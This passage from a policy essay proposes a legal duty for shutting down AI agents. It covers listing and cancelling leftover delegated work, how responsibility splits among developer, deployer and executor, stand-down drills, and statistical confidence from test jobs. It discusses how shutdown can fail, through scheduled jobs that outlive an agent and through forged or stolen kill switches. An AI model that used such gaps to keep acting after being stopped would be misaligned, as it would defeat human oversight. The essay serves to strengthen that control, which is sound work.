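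Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, points out that killing an agent doesn't stop a cyber attack it has already set in motion. He thinks a kill switch must cover an agent's actions and the systems it can access, as well as its reasoning. He adds that a shutdown order has no effect on criminals who run their own copies of a model, that people can't stop an attack they haven't noticed, and that attackers could try to steal the switch or fake an order. These are good reasons to protect the switch and not to rely on it alone. His point about an attack already under way is a reason to write a wider shutdown duty rather than to have none.

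### A testable duty on leftover work

A duty to "shut down" an agent is difficult to test if nobody has defined what must have stopped. A more precise law could require a company to do the following when it stops an agent:

- produce a list of the work the agent has handed over, with the executor that holds each item
- prevent new effects under the agent's authority within a fixed time, except for items that a named person has allowed to finish
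- record an outcome for every item, including "unknown" where the evidence is missing

The exception for approved items matters because a rule that cancelled everything could leave a bank transfer half done. The law also shouldn't penalise companies more for truthfully reporting a task's status as "unknown" than for falsely reporting it as "stopped", or they would have a reason to overreport successful shutdowns.

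The time limit should depend on how fast an executor can act. A one-hour limit would be more than enough for the nightly job but would let all 3,000 reminders go out. Even a one-minute limit would let 600 go out, so a law could instead cap the number or total value of late effects for fast systems such as payments.

No single company can meet the whole duty. The table shows what the developer, deployer and executor can each do. The developer makes the model, the deployer uses the agent in its business, and the executor carries out the work that remains after the agent is stopped.

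| Demand | Developer | Deployer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Yes, by stopping inference | Yes, through the harness | Only if it also hosts the agent |
| List the leftover work | Only jobs on its own platform | Yes, if it records what the agent hands over | Only its own part, and only if requests identify the agent |
| Cancel or refuse the work | Only on its own platform | Where the executor offers a way | Yes, until the commit point |
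| Show what happened after the stop | For its own platform | By collecting executors' records | From its own log |

The main duty probably belongs with the deployer, which decides what the agent may connect to and can keep the list. The developer should answer for scheduled tasks on its own servers. Executors would need a narrower duty to accept an identifier for the agent's run, cancel work by that identifier, and report what remains. Applying this duty to every small web service would be a large burden, so a legislator could begin with payment companies, large mail providers and cloud schedulers, which already identify their customers and often offer some form of cancellation. For other executors, the law could restrict what the deployer lets an agent do, for example by requiring a person's approval for any action the executor can't cancel.

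A regulator could test the duty with a stand-down drill, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. The article recommends running the drill with teams of agents. To cover leftover work as well, the tester would first have the agent create harmless jobs of each kind, such as a cron entry, a queued message, a scheduled email and a workflow with a timer. The organisation passes only if none of them takes effect after the time limit.

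When every job in a test stops, the result is stronger evidence if the test included more jobs. If a fraction *p* of jobs escapes the stop and each test is independent, the chance that all *n* test jobs stop is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an escape rate of 5%, 59 jobs would all stop only about 4.9% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). A company that stops all 59 can therefore be about 95% confident that its true escape rate is below 5%, but only for the kinds of job it tested. To test a three-day timer without waiting three days, the tester can run a copy of the workflow engine with its clock moved forward.
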